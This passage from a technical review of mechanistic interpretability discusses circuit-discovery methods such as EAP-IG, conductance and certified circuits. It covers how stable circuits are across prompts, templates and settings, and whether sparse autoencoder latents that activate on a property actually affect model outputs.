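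EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in z, as if z changed at a constant rate along the way. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiply each gradient by the change in z over that step. This quantity is known as conductance, and they call the method CEAP:

CEAP(u → v) = Σ (z(xₖ₊₁) − z(xₖ)) · ∇m(xₖ).

A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an input x runs from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first computes a = x² and contributes a², and the second computes b = x and contributes 0.8b. Over the whole path, the first branch adds 1 to the output and the second adds 0.8.

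For the first branch, the gradient is 2a, or 2x², and its average over the path is 2/3. Since a changes by 1, integrated gradients gives a score of 0.67. For the second branch, the gradient is constant at 0.8, so the score is 0.8. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the branches in the wrong order. Conductance weights each gradient by how far a moves at that point, 2x dx, so the first branch's score is the integral of 2x² · 2x from 0 to 1, which is 1.

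| Method | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 1 | 0.8 |
| Gradient at x = 0 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gradient at x = 1 only | 2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.8 |

Integrated gradients gives an inaccurate score because it weights both halves of the path equally, even though *a* covers three quarters of its distance in the second half, where the gradient is also steepest.

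Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches correctly, while integrated gradients may misrank them. A transformer's later layers mix the branches in nonlinear ways, so the proof doesn't cover a whole model. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's but not consistently more so. Wu and colleagues suggest that patching the excluded edges moves the activations off the path along which the method computed its scores.

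### The same edge on different prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt of two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The standard deviation of an edge's true effect was often about half the mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their mean.

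EAP's estimates generally varied less than the true effects in absolute terms, as measured by standard deviation, but their means were smaller still.

An edge's average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If an edge has a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 0.05. But even an error this small can change which edges are included in the circuit when their effects are close to the cut-off. Suppose a second edge has a mean effect of 0.95 and the same standard deviation, and the circuit has room for only one of the two. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker edge will have the higher average in about 24 per cent of datasets with 100 prompts, but in almost none with 10,000.

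If a component matters for one kind of prompt and not for another, its average importance can misrepresent both, and adding more prompts does not fix this. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two such cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important on the IOI task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave an apple to". The average over all prompts was therefore inaccurate for both word orders.

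The second case is steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly under steering, but responses to a significant fraction of the prompts moved the opposite way. Someone who relied on the average would wrongly expect the vector to work on those prompts.

The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. A researcher with a prior reason to suspect a factor, such as word order, can also calculate how much of the variance it explains. But trying factors until one fits, or removing prompts until the variance looks small, would produce false discoveries. A large variance can have causes other than a hidden subgroup.

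### How much the circuits overlap

Researchers commonly compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges with 14 in common have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. To vary the data, they bootstrapped it, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts occurred several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets from the same broad distribution and paraphrased the prompts.

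The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the second column averages the published results for the five model-task combinations common to all three tests. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Without subject–verb agreement | Mean circuit error |
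|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that they share about 72 per cent of their edges, and an index of 0.8 means about 89 per cent.

The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is surprising because its datasets all reuse the same prompts and should resemble each other at least as much as newly generated ones do. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, the circuit error was 0.66 in the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, so the two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling. Méloux and colleagues infer that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but the table is weak evidence for that.

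Many of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, which makes their instability less informative. On subject–verb agreement, the bootstrap circuits for the two Llama models disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts. GPT-2 small on the IOI task is a better test, because its circuits had an error of only 0.11. Their mean index was 0.67, so even fairly good circuits changed noticeably with the sample.

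Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task they bootstrapped, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes, with a perfect 1.00. For that combination, nearly every configuration they tried produced a circuit with a single edge. Because a circuit can be stable just by having very few edges, a stability threshold needs to be accompanied by the circuit's size and error.

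### Changing the settings

Changing the settings on a fixed dataset could make an even larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations with the most typical circuit for each task. On Greater-Than, one configuration differed from the typical one by taking the median effect across prompts instead of the sum and patching in counterfactual values instead of means. The two circuits, one with 10 edges and the other with 28, shared three edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the IOI task, the lowest index was 0.071, for circuits of nine and six edges with one edge in common. Subject–verb agreement was less sensitive, with indices of at least 0.53.

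On the IOI task, the five configurations that patched in counterfactual values gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69 and the same KL divergence from the full model. This would happen if none of the circuits contained enough of the mechanism to affect the output. In that case, the circuits differ because the configurations rank different edges first, and they shouldn't be read as rival explanations of the same behaviour.

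In GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, the team varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in over 80 per cent of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30 per cent. So the settings changed much of each circuit but left a small core mostly intact. The Jaccard index treats every edge as equally important, and the team acknowledges that a measure weighted by importance might show a stable core, with most of the changes among the other edges.

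The counterfactual input is another setting. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues created it by adding random noise to the token vectors, much as in causal tracing, and varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5. The Jaccard index varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amplitude changes what the experiment measures, because the components that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one. Some of the instability therefore reflects this change rather than measurement error. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes, which would identify the edges that matter across the whole range.

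### Circuits that depend on the template

Better estimates can reduce the instability that comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues tested CEAP in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the same three tasks. They drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each, and compared all six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, depending on the model, task and template. CEAP's circuits also reproduced the behaviour well, which matters because a method could achieve high overlap by returning the same circuit for every task.

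The team kept the templates separate in this test because the template strongly affected the circuit. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for names or nouns. To measure its influence, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, the circuits fell into two groups that corresponded to different templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The template also visibly affected the circuits on the IOI task and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

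Wu and colleagues argue that because a task can have unlimited templates, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for it, and nobody can reliably predict how intervening on a known circuit will affect an unfamiliar template. They consider this a defect of the models, because a person can solve all the prompts with one procedure, so a model that uses several is doing redundant work.

The agreement templates differ in which noun the verb has to agree with. After "The teacher next to the parents", it has to agree with the first noun, "teacher", but after "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"), it has to agree with the second, "parent". The model needs to retrieve information from different places in the sentence, so some difference between the circuits is unsurprising. The results show that "subject–verb agreement" covers more than one mechanism in GPT-2 small,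 but they are weaker evidence that the model duplicates work it could do once.

One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows that a circuit failed to transfer to another prompt, but not that it reversed the intended effect. They took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. It was 0.12 for the full model, 0.07 for the second prompt's own circuit and −0.22 for the transferred circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that the transferred circuit pushes the model the wrong way. But all edges outside the circuit keep their values from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", where the other verb form is correct, so a circuit that did nothing would probably also score below zero.

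They also tested whether sparse models, which are trained with most weights set to zero, use one circuit for all templates. The task was to close a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. Circuits from different templates had a mean Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights and 0.37 in a comparable dense model, so sparsity had not merged the circuits. Among the sparse models, the index rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks also rose. The sparser models may have been reusing the same few parts for every task.

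### Do the two studies disagree about paraphrase?

Méloux and colleagues found the highest overlap between circuits when they paraphrased the prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between the circuits for some templates. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier version of the Méloux paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically.

One possible explanation is that Méloux's team found each circuit from a whole dataset, while the template comparison used a separate circuit for each prompt. Averaging over a dataset cancels out much of the variation between individual prompts. If the datasets also contain similar mixtures of wordings, their averages will be similar even if each wording has its own mechanism.

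The circuits also differed in size. Most of those listed in Méloux's comparison of settings have fewer than 35 edges, whereas the single-prompt circuits have hundreds or thousands. A small circuit may contain only the edges needed for every wording, while a large one can also include many used for only one template.

Templates differed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, the task that Méloux's team did not paraphrase. The difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation, because templates also mattered on the other two tasks. The results are compatible, but neither study isolates the cause. Isolating it would require averaging over many prompts within each template, then comparing circuits of equal size across templates.

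### When a circuit scores badly on some prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can still have a terrible score on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q(circuit)/Q(model)|,

where Q is the change in the metric from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. Suppose the circuit's change falls short of the model's by 0.2. If the model's change is 2, U is 0.1. If the model's change is 0.01, U is 20, although the circuit's output is no further from the model's than before.

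This matches results from GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement. Unfaithfulness was highest on prompts where the model's own change was close to zero, but the absolute gap between circuit and model was usually larger where the model's change was large. The score can also vary erratically with circuit size. On prompt 78, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit.

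Small denominators explain the extreme values, but a second effect, which the team calls selective contribution scaling, also contributes. When the model's change is larger, the scores of the most important edges grow more than those of the many minor ones. On prompts with a small change, the minor edges make up more of the total, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it. The circuit really does cover less of the computation on those prompts, even if the consequences for the output are small.

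Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before taking the ratio. In the example above, averaging the two values of U gives 10.05, while the pooled calculation gives 0.4/2.01, or about 0.2. The pooled figure is more sensible here, but errors can cancel. If the circuit overshot by 0.2 on one prompt and fell short by 0.2 on the other, the pooled unfaithfulness would be zero. Reporting the absolute gap for each prompt would avoid both problems.

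### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) builds stability into the search for a circuit, rather than measuring it afterwards. The procedure deletes each prompt in the dataset with probability p, runs an existing method such as EAP-IG on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. An edge enters the certified circuit only if the existing method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with a statistical margin that gives 99.9 per cent confidence.

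The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts. With probability at least pʳ, the random deletions remove every changed prompt, and the method then receives the same data as it would have before the change. An edge's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. The largest such r is

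r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, which gives r = 9. If up to nine prompts were changed in any way, more than half of the runs would still select each certified edge.

They describe the circuit as unchanged, which is a stronger claim than their argument establishes. After nine changes, a selection rate of 0.90 could fall to 0.53. Most runs would still select the edge, but its selection rate would be below the 0.9 threshold, so repeating the full procedure could give a smaller circuit.

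The largest guarantees also require deleting almost all of the data. With p = 0.99, the formula gives r between 42 and 59 for the paper's thresholds. But a random draw from 100 prompts then keeps only one on average, and about 37 per cent of draws keep none. For circuits in the image classifier ResNet-101, where p was 0.6, r was only 1.

On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits, which discard unstable edges, matched the accuracy of EAP-IG's circuits with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. The guarantee covers only changes in the data. A different replacement value, metric or scoring method could still change the circuit, and another circuit might explain the behaviour equally well.

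### When more data would not help

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines that last possibility, using the term "identifiable" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for validity. If several incompatible candidates meet them, the explanation is non-identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind will not settle which is right.

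They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the researchers could test all of them, without sampling noise. The networks were also small enough for the researchers to enumerate the candidate explanations.

In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and the neurons in a given circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in several ways. A second test started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, as in distributed alignment search. Each algorithm matched the network in several places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

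Redundancy can make a search's results stable even when another circuit is just as good. If components A and B can each produce the right answer alone, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the model perfectly on every input. A search that always picks A will return the same circuit for every dataset. The Jaccard index between those circuits will be 1, and the search will pass any test of stability.

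Instability also doesn't show that several explanations are correct, because circuits can be unstable even when only one is. In the earlier example of two edges with mean effects of 1 and 0.95, the stronger edge is the right choice, but the other scores higher in a quarter of small datasets. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat the instability in their 2026 study as consistent with non-identifiability but not as proof of it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes clustered around several values, which might mean that the method was switching between distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

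Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. The XOR paper suggests that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer needs stricter criteria. One could require a circuit to include every component that contributes to the behaviour or can take it over. In the example with A and B, this would rule out both one-component circuits. Hanna and colleagues expect that few circuits would be both faithful and complete in this sense. But testing completeness requires comparing the circuit with the full model under many ablations, which takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which ablations to choose.

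## Sparse autoencoder features: from what activates to what has an effect

The edges of a circuit connect whole heads and MLPs, each of which can carry information about many properties at once. Researchers who want smaller units often use latents, the units that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Each latent tends to activate on inputs that share something recognisable. Researchers usually find latents through these activation patterns, then ablate or steer them as if the patterns had already shown how the latents affect the output.

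### How to remove or add a latent

An SAE's encoder computes a score for every latent from the activation h, and a selection rule turns the scores into values z that are never negative. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction d and adds up the results, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out. With b for a constant vector, the activation is

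h = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ + e.

The error term e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

To ablate latent j, a researcher subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation and lets the rest of the model run. To steer with it, the researcher adds a chosen multiple of dⱼ or clamps zⱼ to a chosen value. If zⱼ is 3 on some token, ablation subtracts 3dⱼ, and clamping zⱼ to 10 adds 7dⱼ. If zⱼ is 0, ablation does nothing, but steering can still change the activation.

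The error term can distort the score if the researcher drops it from only one of the two runs. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5.0. Replacing the real activation with its reconstruction lowers the difference to 4.2, and removing the latent as well lowers it to 4.0. The latent contributes 0.2, but comparing the last run with the intact model would give 1.0. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing reconstructions with and without the latent. Keeping the error term in both runs also works.

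### Activation without effect

A latent can track a property closely and still have no effect on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions in which operators come before their operands. One latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. They clamped it to its largest value, to zero and to the negative of its largest value. In all four reported examples, the model still wrote the number of expressions the sequence required. A latent for adjectives in a simple English grammar also had essentially no effect.

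A latent's activation pattern has the same problem as a probe, because it is also a correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out exactly what such a correlation does not determine.

### The effect of a specified edit

They start by fixing the quantity to estimate. An edit Δ(h) is a change to the activation, such as subtracting a latent's contribution. Let F be the output metric, here the log-probability of the right answer. The first-order effect of the edit is

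α = E[ Δ(h) · ∇F(h) ],

where E is the average over prompts. This is the attribution patching formula, with the edit in place of the difference between two prompts.

We generally cannot determine α from observed activations and outputs alone. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the second is 0 on every prompt in the dataset. The output could be either h₁ or h₁ + 5h₂. Both formulas fit every observation, so every correlation and probe result is the same under both. But adding 1 to the second coordinate changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second.

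Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If the average edit lies even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ, the data are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because the samples were small. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and the largest group had eleven prompts, which can differ in at most ten independent directions. A larger dataset would cover more of the directions, but a researcher with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient, whatever the size of the dataset.

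### Why a probe's prediction differs from the effect

A correlation ranks latents but does not predict how far the output will move. To predict this, Guo and colleagues regress the output on the latent's score at the final token and multiply the slope by the size of the edit. They prove that the difference between this prediction and α is exactly the sum of three terms.

The first, the Stein residual, appears when the output does not change at a constant rate as the score changes. Suppose the score is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output equals the score at both values but is flat near each. Regressing the output on the score gives a slope of 1, although a small edit to the score does not change the output on any prompt.

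The omitted-variable term appears when other parts of the activation vary along with the latent. In the paper's example, two coordinates are always equal and only the second affects the output. A probe on the first coordinate has a slope of 1 because the output rises whenever that coordinate does, but editing that coordinate alone has no effect. The term also covers edits at token positions the probe does not read.

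The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. Suppose a latent has a value of 4 on one prompt in four and 0 on the others, and the output's gradient with respect to it is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 4 on a quarter of the prompts, an average fall of 1. Multiplying the average value, 1, by the average gradient, 0.25, gives a fall of only 0.25. This error is especially likely for latents that activate rarely.

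### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE, using tasks such as naming capitals, simple arithmetic and IOI. They selected candidate latents with FDFI, a statistical method for ranking correlated inputs by importance, then ablated each candidate alone and compared the change with two predictions. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

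| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Mean error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The probe scores below chance on sign mostly because of how it is scored. It reads only the final token, so it predicts no change for any latent that is inactive there, and the paper counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Probes that average over all positions give a fairer comparison. Their predictions had the opposite sign to the first-order effect for 16 to 54 per cent of latents, and for about half in the two Gemma models. The probes were therefore uninformative about sign in those two models, but not systematically wrong. Comparing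 signs alone also overstates the gradient's advantage there, since its predictions correlated only moderately with the true effects.

For small steering edits, the gradient estimate was almost exact. When the team steered by a latent's largest observed activation, the error was more than half the estimate's size for 4 to 24 per cent of the FDFI candidates, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the error was that large for 65 to 74 per cent of them. Strong steering therefore requires measuring the effect at the intended strength.

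The choice of score also changes which latents a researcher would pick. For each task, the team chose up to ten latents by their estimated joint effect and ablated them on new prompts. These sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 combinations, but the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically reliable. Sets chosen for a large estimated effect should have a large effect, so the result mainly shows that the estimates hold on new prompts.

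In one example of this difference, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranks first of 39 raises this probability to 0.353, while ablating the latent it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The gradient closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues call the example post hoc because they wrote the rule for selecting it after seeing the overall results and required a case in which the gradient-based set had done better. The example therefore doesn't show how common such cases are.

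The same task shows that summing the estimates for single latents can mispredict the effect of ablating them together. On "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the summed estimates for two sets of ten latents predicted that ablating either set would raise the answer's probability, but both ablations lowered it. Ablating single latents from those sets had effects close to their estimates.

### Names in the indirect object task

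The gap between activation and effect also appears in the IOI task. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of IOI prompts. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name.

Ablating one such latent lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and hardly changed it on other prompts. Ablating fifteen together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4 per cent of prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the network has redundant pathways.

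The test is weaker than the number fifteen makes it seem. The ten most selective latents respond to ten different names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so ablating the whole set removes little more from a given prompt than ablating the one latent for its answer. The model also starts with a margin of 3.7 logits, so a loss of 0.7 would rarely flip an answer even if nothing else represented the name. A stronger test would remove every latent that responds to the same name.

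Munigety also found that more selective latents tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), though with only ten latents, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Still, selectivity was a poor guide to importance. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The latent for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but ablating it caused a drop of 1.16 logits.

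Rewording the prompts showed the difference between activation and effect more clearly. In the new version, the two people "arrived at" a place and "it was" one of them "who handed" over the object. The latents' activations fell by only 10 to 20 per cent, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model's logit difference fell only from 3.73 to 3.22, so a weaker answer overall cannot account for the change. A latent may therefore still detect a name reliably but be much less useful for changing the answer.

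### Latents for single words

The simplest latents to check are those that respond to one word and its variants, because ablating them should lower that word's logit. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating these latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating random latents with similar activations did.

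The team had chosen latents whose directions point towards the word's embedding, so removing one might lower the logit for purely geometric reasons. To check this, they compared the results with control latents matched for alignment with an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

"Necessary" is nevertheless a strong word for this result. In Gemma-2-2B with the public GemmaScope SAEs, the average fall was 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Content nouns made up about half of the latents, and ablation moved the word's logit by more than 0.1 for only 13 per cent of them. A large sample can make a small average effect highly significant, but significance is little evidence of how much the model relies on any one latent.

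The result also varied with the SAE. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues converted the edited activation directly into logits and checked whether the word stayed within twice its original rank. It did for 96 to 98 per cent of latents in two Llama-based models with LlamaScope SAEs, and for 62 to 71 per cent in two Gemma-2 models with GemmaScope SAEs. They interpreted the high percentages as a sign of redundancy, with other latents still representing the word. But ablating a latent that contributed little would also leave the rank almost unchanged. The models differed along with the SAEs, so the gap may not be due to the SAEs alone.

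Gemma-3-1B gives a cleaner comparison because the team studied it with two kinds of SAE. The word kept its rank for 91 per cent of latents with GemmaScope and 68 per cent with BatchTopK. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the SAEs, or the latents selected from them, divide up its activations.

### Latents that match a feature but never activate

Researchers also commonly identify a latent by its direction. If they know a feature's direction, they find the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to it and check whether the similarity passes a threshold. But the decoder direction only determines what the latent adds once the encoder has activated it.

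Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited matches between SAE latents and known features in a small network. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. In a good SAE, all 22 had a matching latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of these latents had similarities above 0.999 but never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect.

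The paper's headline figure is that 77 per cent of matches (17 of 22) in a deliberately poor SAE were inert. That figure includes the best match for every feature, although only about one in nine matches in that SAE met the threshold of 0.90. In a rerun that counted only matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in the good SAE.

The inert matches in the good SAE arose because the network had stored pairs of features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each axis, and because a latent's value cannot be negative, each latent activated for only one feature of its pair. Steering with a negative value still raised the other feature, in one case by about 310 times as much as it moved the remaining features on average. So a latent with an ablation score of exactly zero can still steer a feature very effectively, and successful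 steering does not show that the latent is normally active for that feature.

Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. The threshold there was only 0.5. Seven concepts passed it, and one of those had an inert latent. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Attribution graphs and the cut-off

An attribution graph uses derivatives to estimate how changing one latent would change the latents at later layers, normally assuming that the set of active latents stays fixed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, shows that this assumption usually fails for TopK SAEs. Across five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

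Suppose an SAE keeps only the two largest scores, and the scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, which puts it below the third. The second latent therefore falls from 3.0 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The standard graph predicts that the second latent falls only to 2.8 and the third stays at 0.

Li corrects the graph by adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the largest scores again. In Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted latents from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. On a ReLU SAE, which has no limit on the number of active latents, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

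The corrected graph predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. On subject–verb agreement, Li wrote each graph's predicted latents back into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true change. The mean error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the corrected graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

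The error term explains the discrepancy. When one latent replaces another, the decoded activation jumps but the model's real activation barely moves, so the error term must jump the other way. Li's test kept the error term at its old value, so nothing cancelled the jump. Much of the switching between latents comes from the SAE's cut-off, so a graph that tracks this switching faithfully may describe the SAE more than the model.

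The cut-off also makes graphs unstable between SAEs. Li trained SAEs on the same model from six random seeds and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of another's latents. This recovered 85 per cent of the graph when the second SAE kept all its latents, but 47 per cent when it kept only the active ones. Restoring the 10 per cent of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73 per cent of this drop. Much of the disagreement was therefore over latents that barely missed the cut-off, as with edges that barely miss inclusion in a circuit.

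### Why an important feature can have a small effect

Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit difference. If an SAE represents it with one latent, ablating that latent lowers the difference by 1. Another SAE for the same model might split the same feature between two latents that contribute 0.4 each and leave 0.2 in the error term. Ablating either latent then lowers the difference by 0.4, and ablating both lowers it by 0.8. Ablating latents can't remove the remaining 0.2, because the error term stays in place.

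Splitting matters in practice because SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 30 per cent of their latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies image models, treats two latents as equivalent even if one has only half the effect of the other. Where one latent corresponds to several in the second SAE, the paper fits a weighted sum of those latents. A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead.

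The error term can also hold real information. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work which found that much of it can be predicted from the original activation. Li's main pair of SAEs left 12.5 and 14.8 per cent of the variance unexplained. Munigety's SAE left under 1 per cent, so the error term is unlikely to explain the small effects there.

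Redundancy differs from splitting in that the latents' separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B and found three latents with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three reduced those answers to placeholder text. Later components may also compensate for the loss of a latent, as they do for the loss of an attention head.

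A latent's effects can also cancel out when averaged across contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few of them changed the logits in a consistent direction. Latents involved in copying were the least consistent, which makes sense because the word to be copied differs from prompt to prompt. The average effect on any particular word could be near zero even if the latent affects the output every time.

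Ablating one latent often misses a real role, so *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers latents in both directions instead. But steering can change the output through a latent that the model was not using, so an effect does not show that the model relied on that latent. Removing everything that carries the property is closer to a test of necessity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) does this with probes instead of latents. It trains a probe for a property, removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. It then ablates all the collected directions in the running model and compares the damage with that from ablating a random subspace of the same size. On a parity task, removing 23 directions from one model brought a fresh probe down to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, and the model lost no performance. In two other models, with 130 and 160 million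 parameters, the procedure destroyed most of the performance. The first result is good evidence that the model did not need the linearly readable information at that layer, although it could still have used a nonlinear code. A null result from ablating a single latent would not have supported that conclusion.

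## Benchmarks for circuits: how well a chosen set of components reproduces behaviour

The effects of single components rarely add up to their joint effect, so researchers still need to test a circuit made of the highest-scoring components as a whole. In the standard test, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full model's. The result depends heavily on the ablation method, and a circuit can score well on this test while missing half of the mechanism.

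### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) is the same average for the full model. C \ K is the circuit without the components in K.

- A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).
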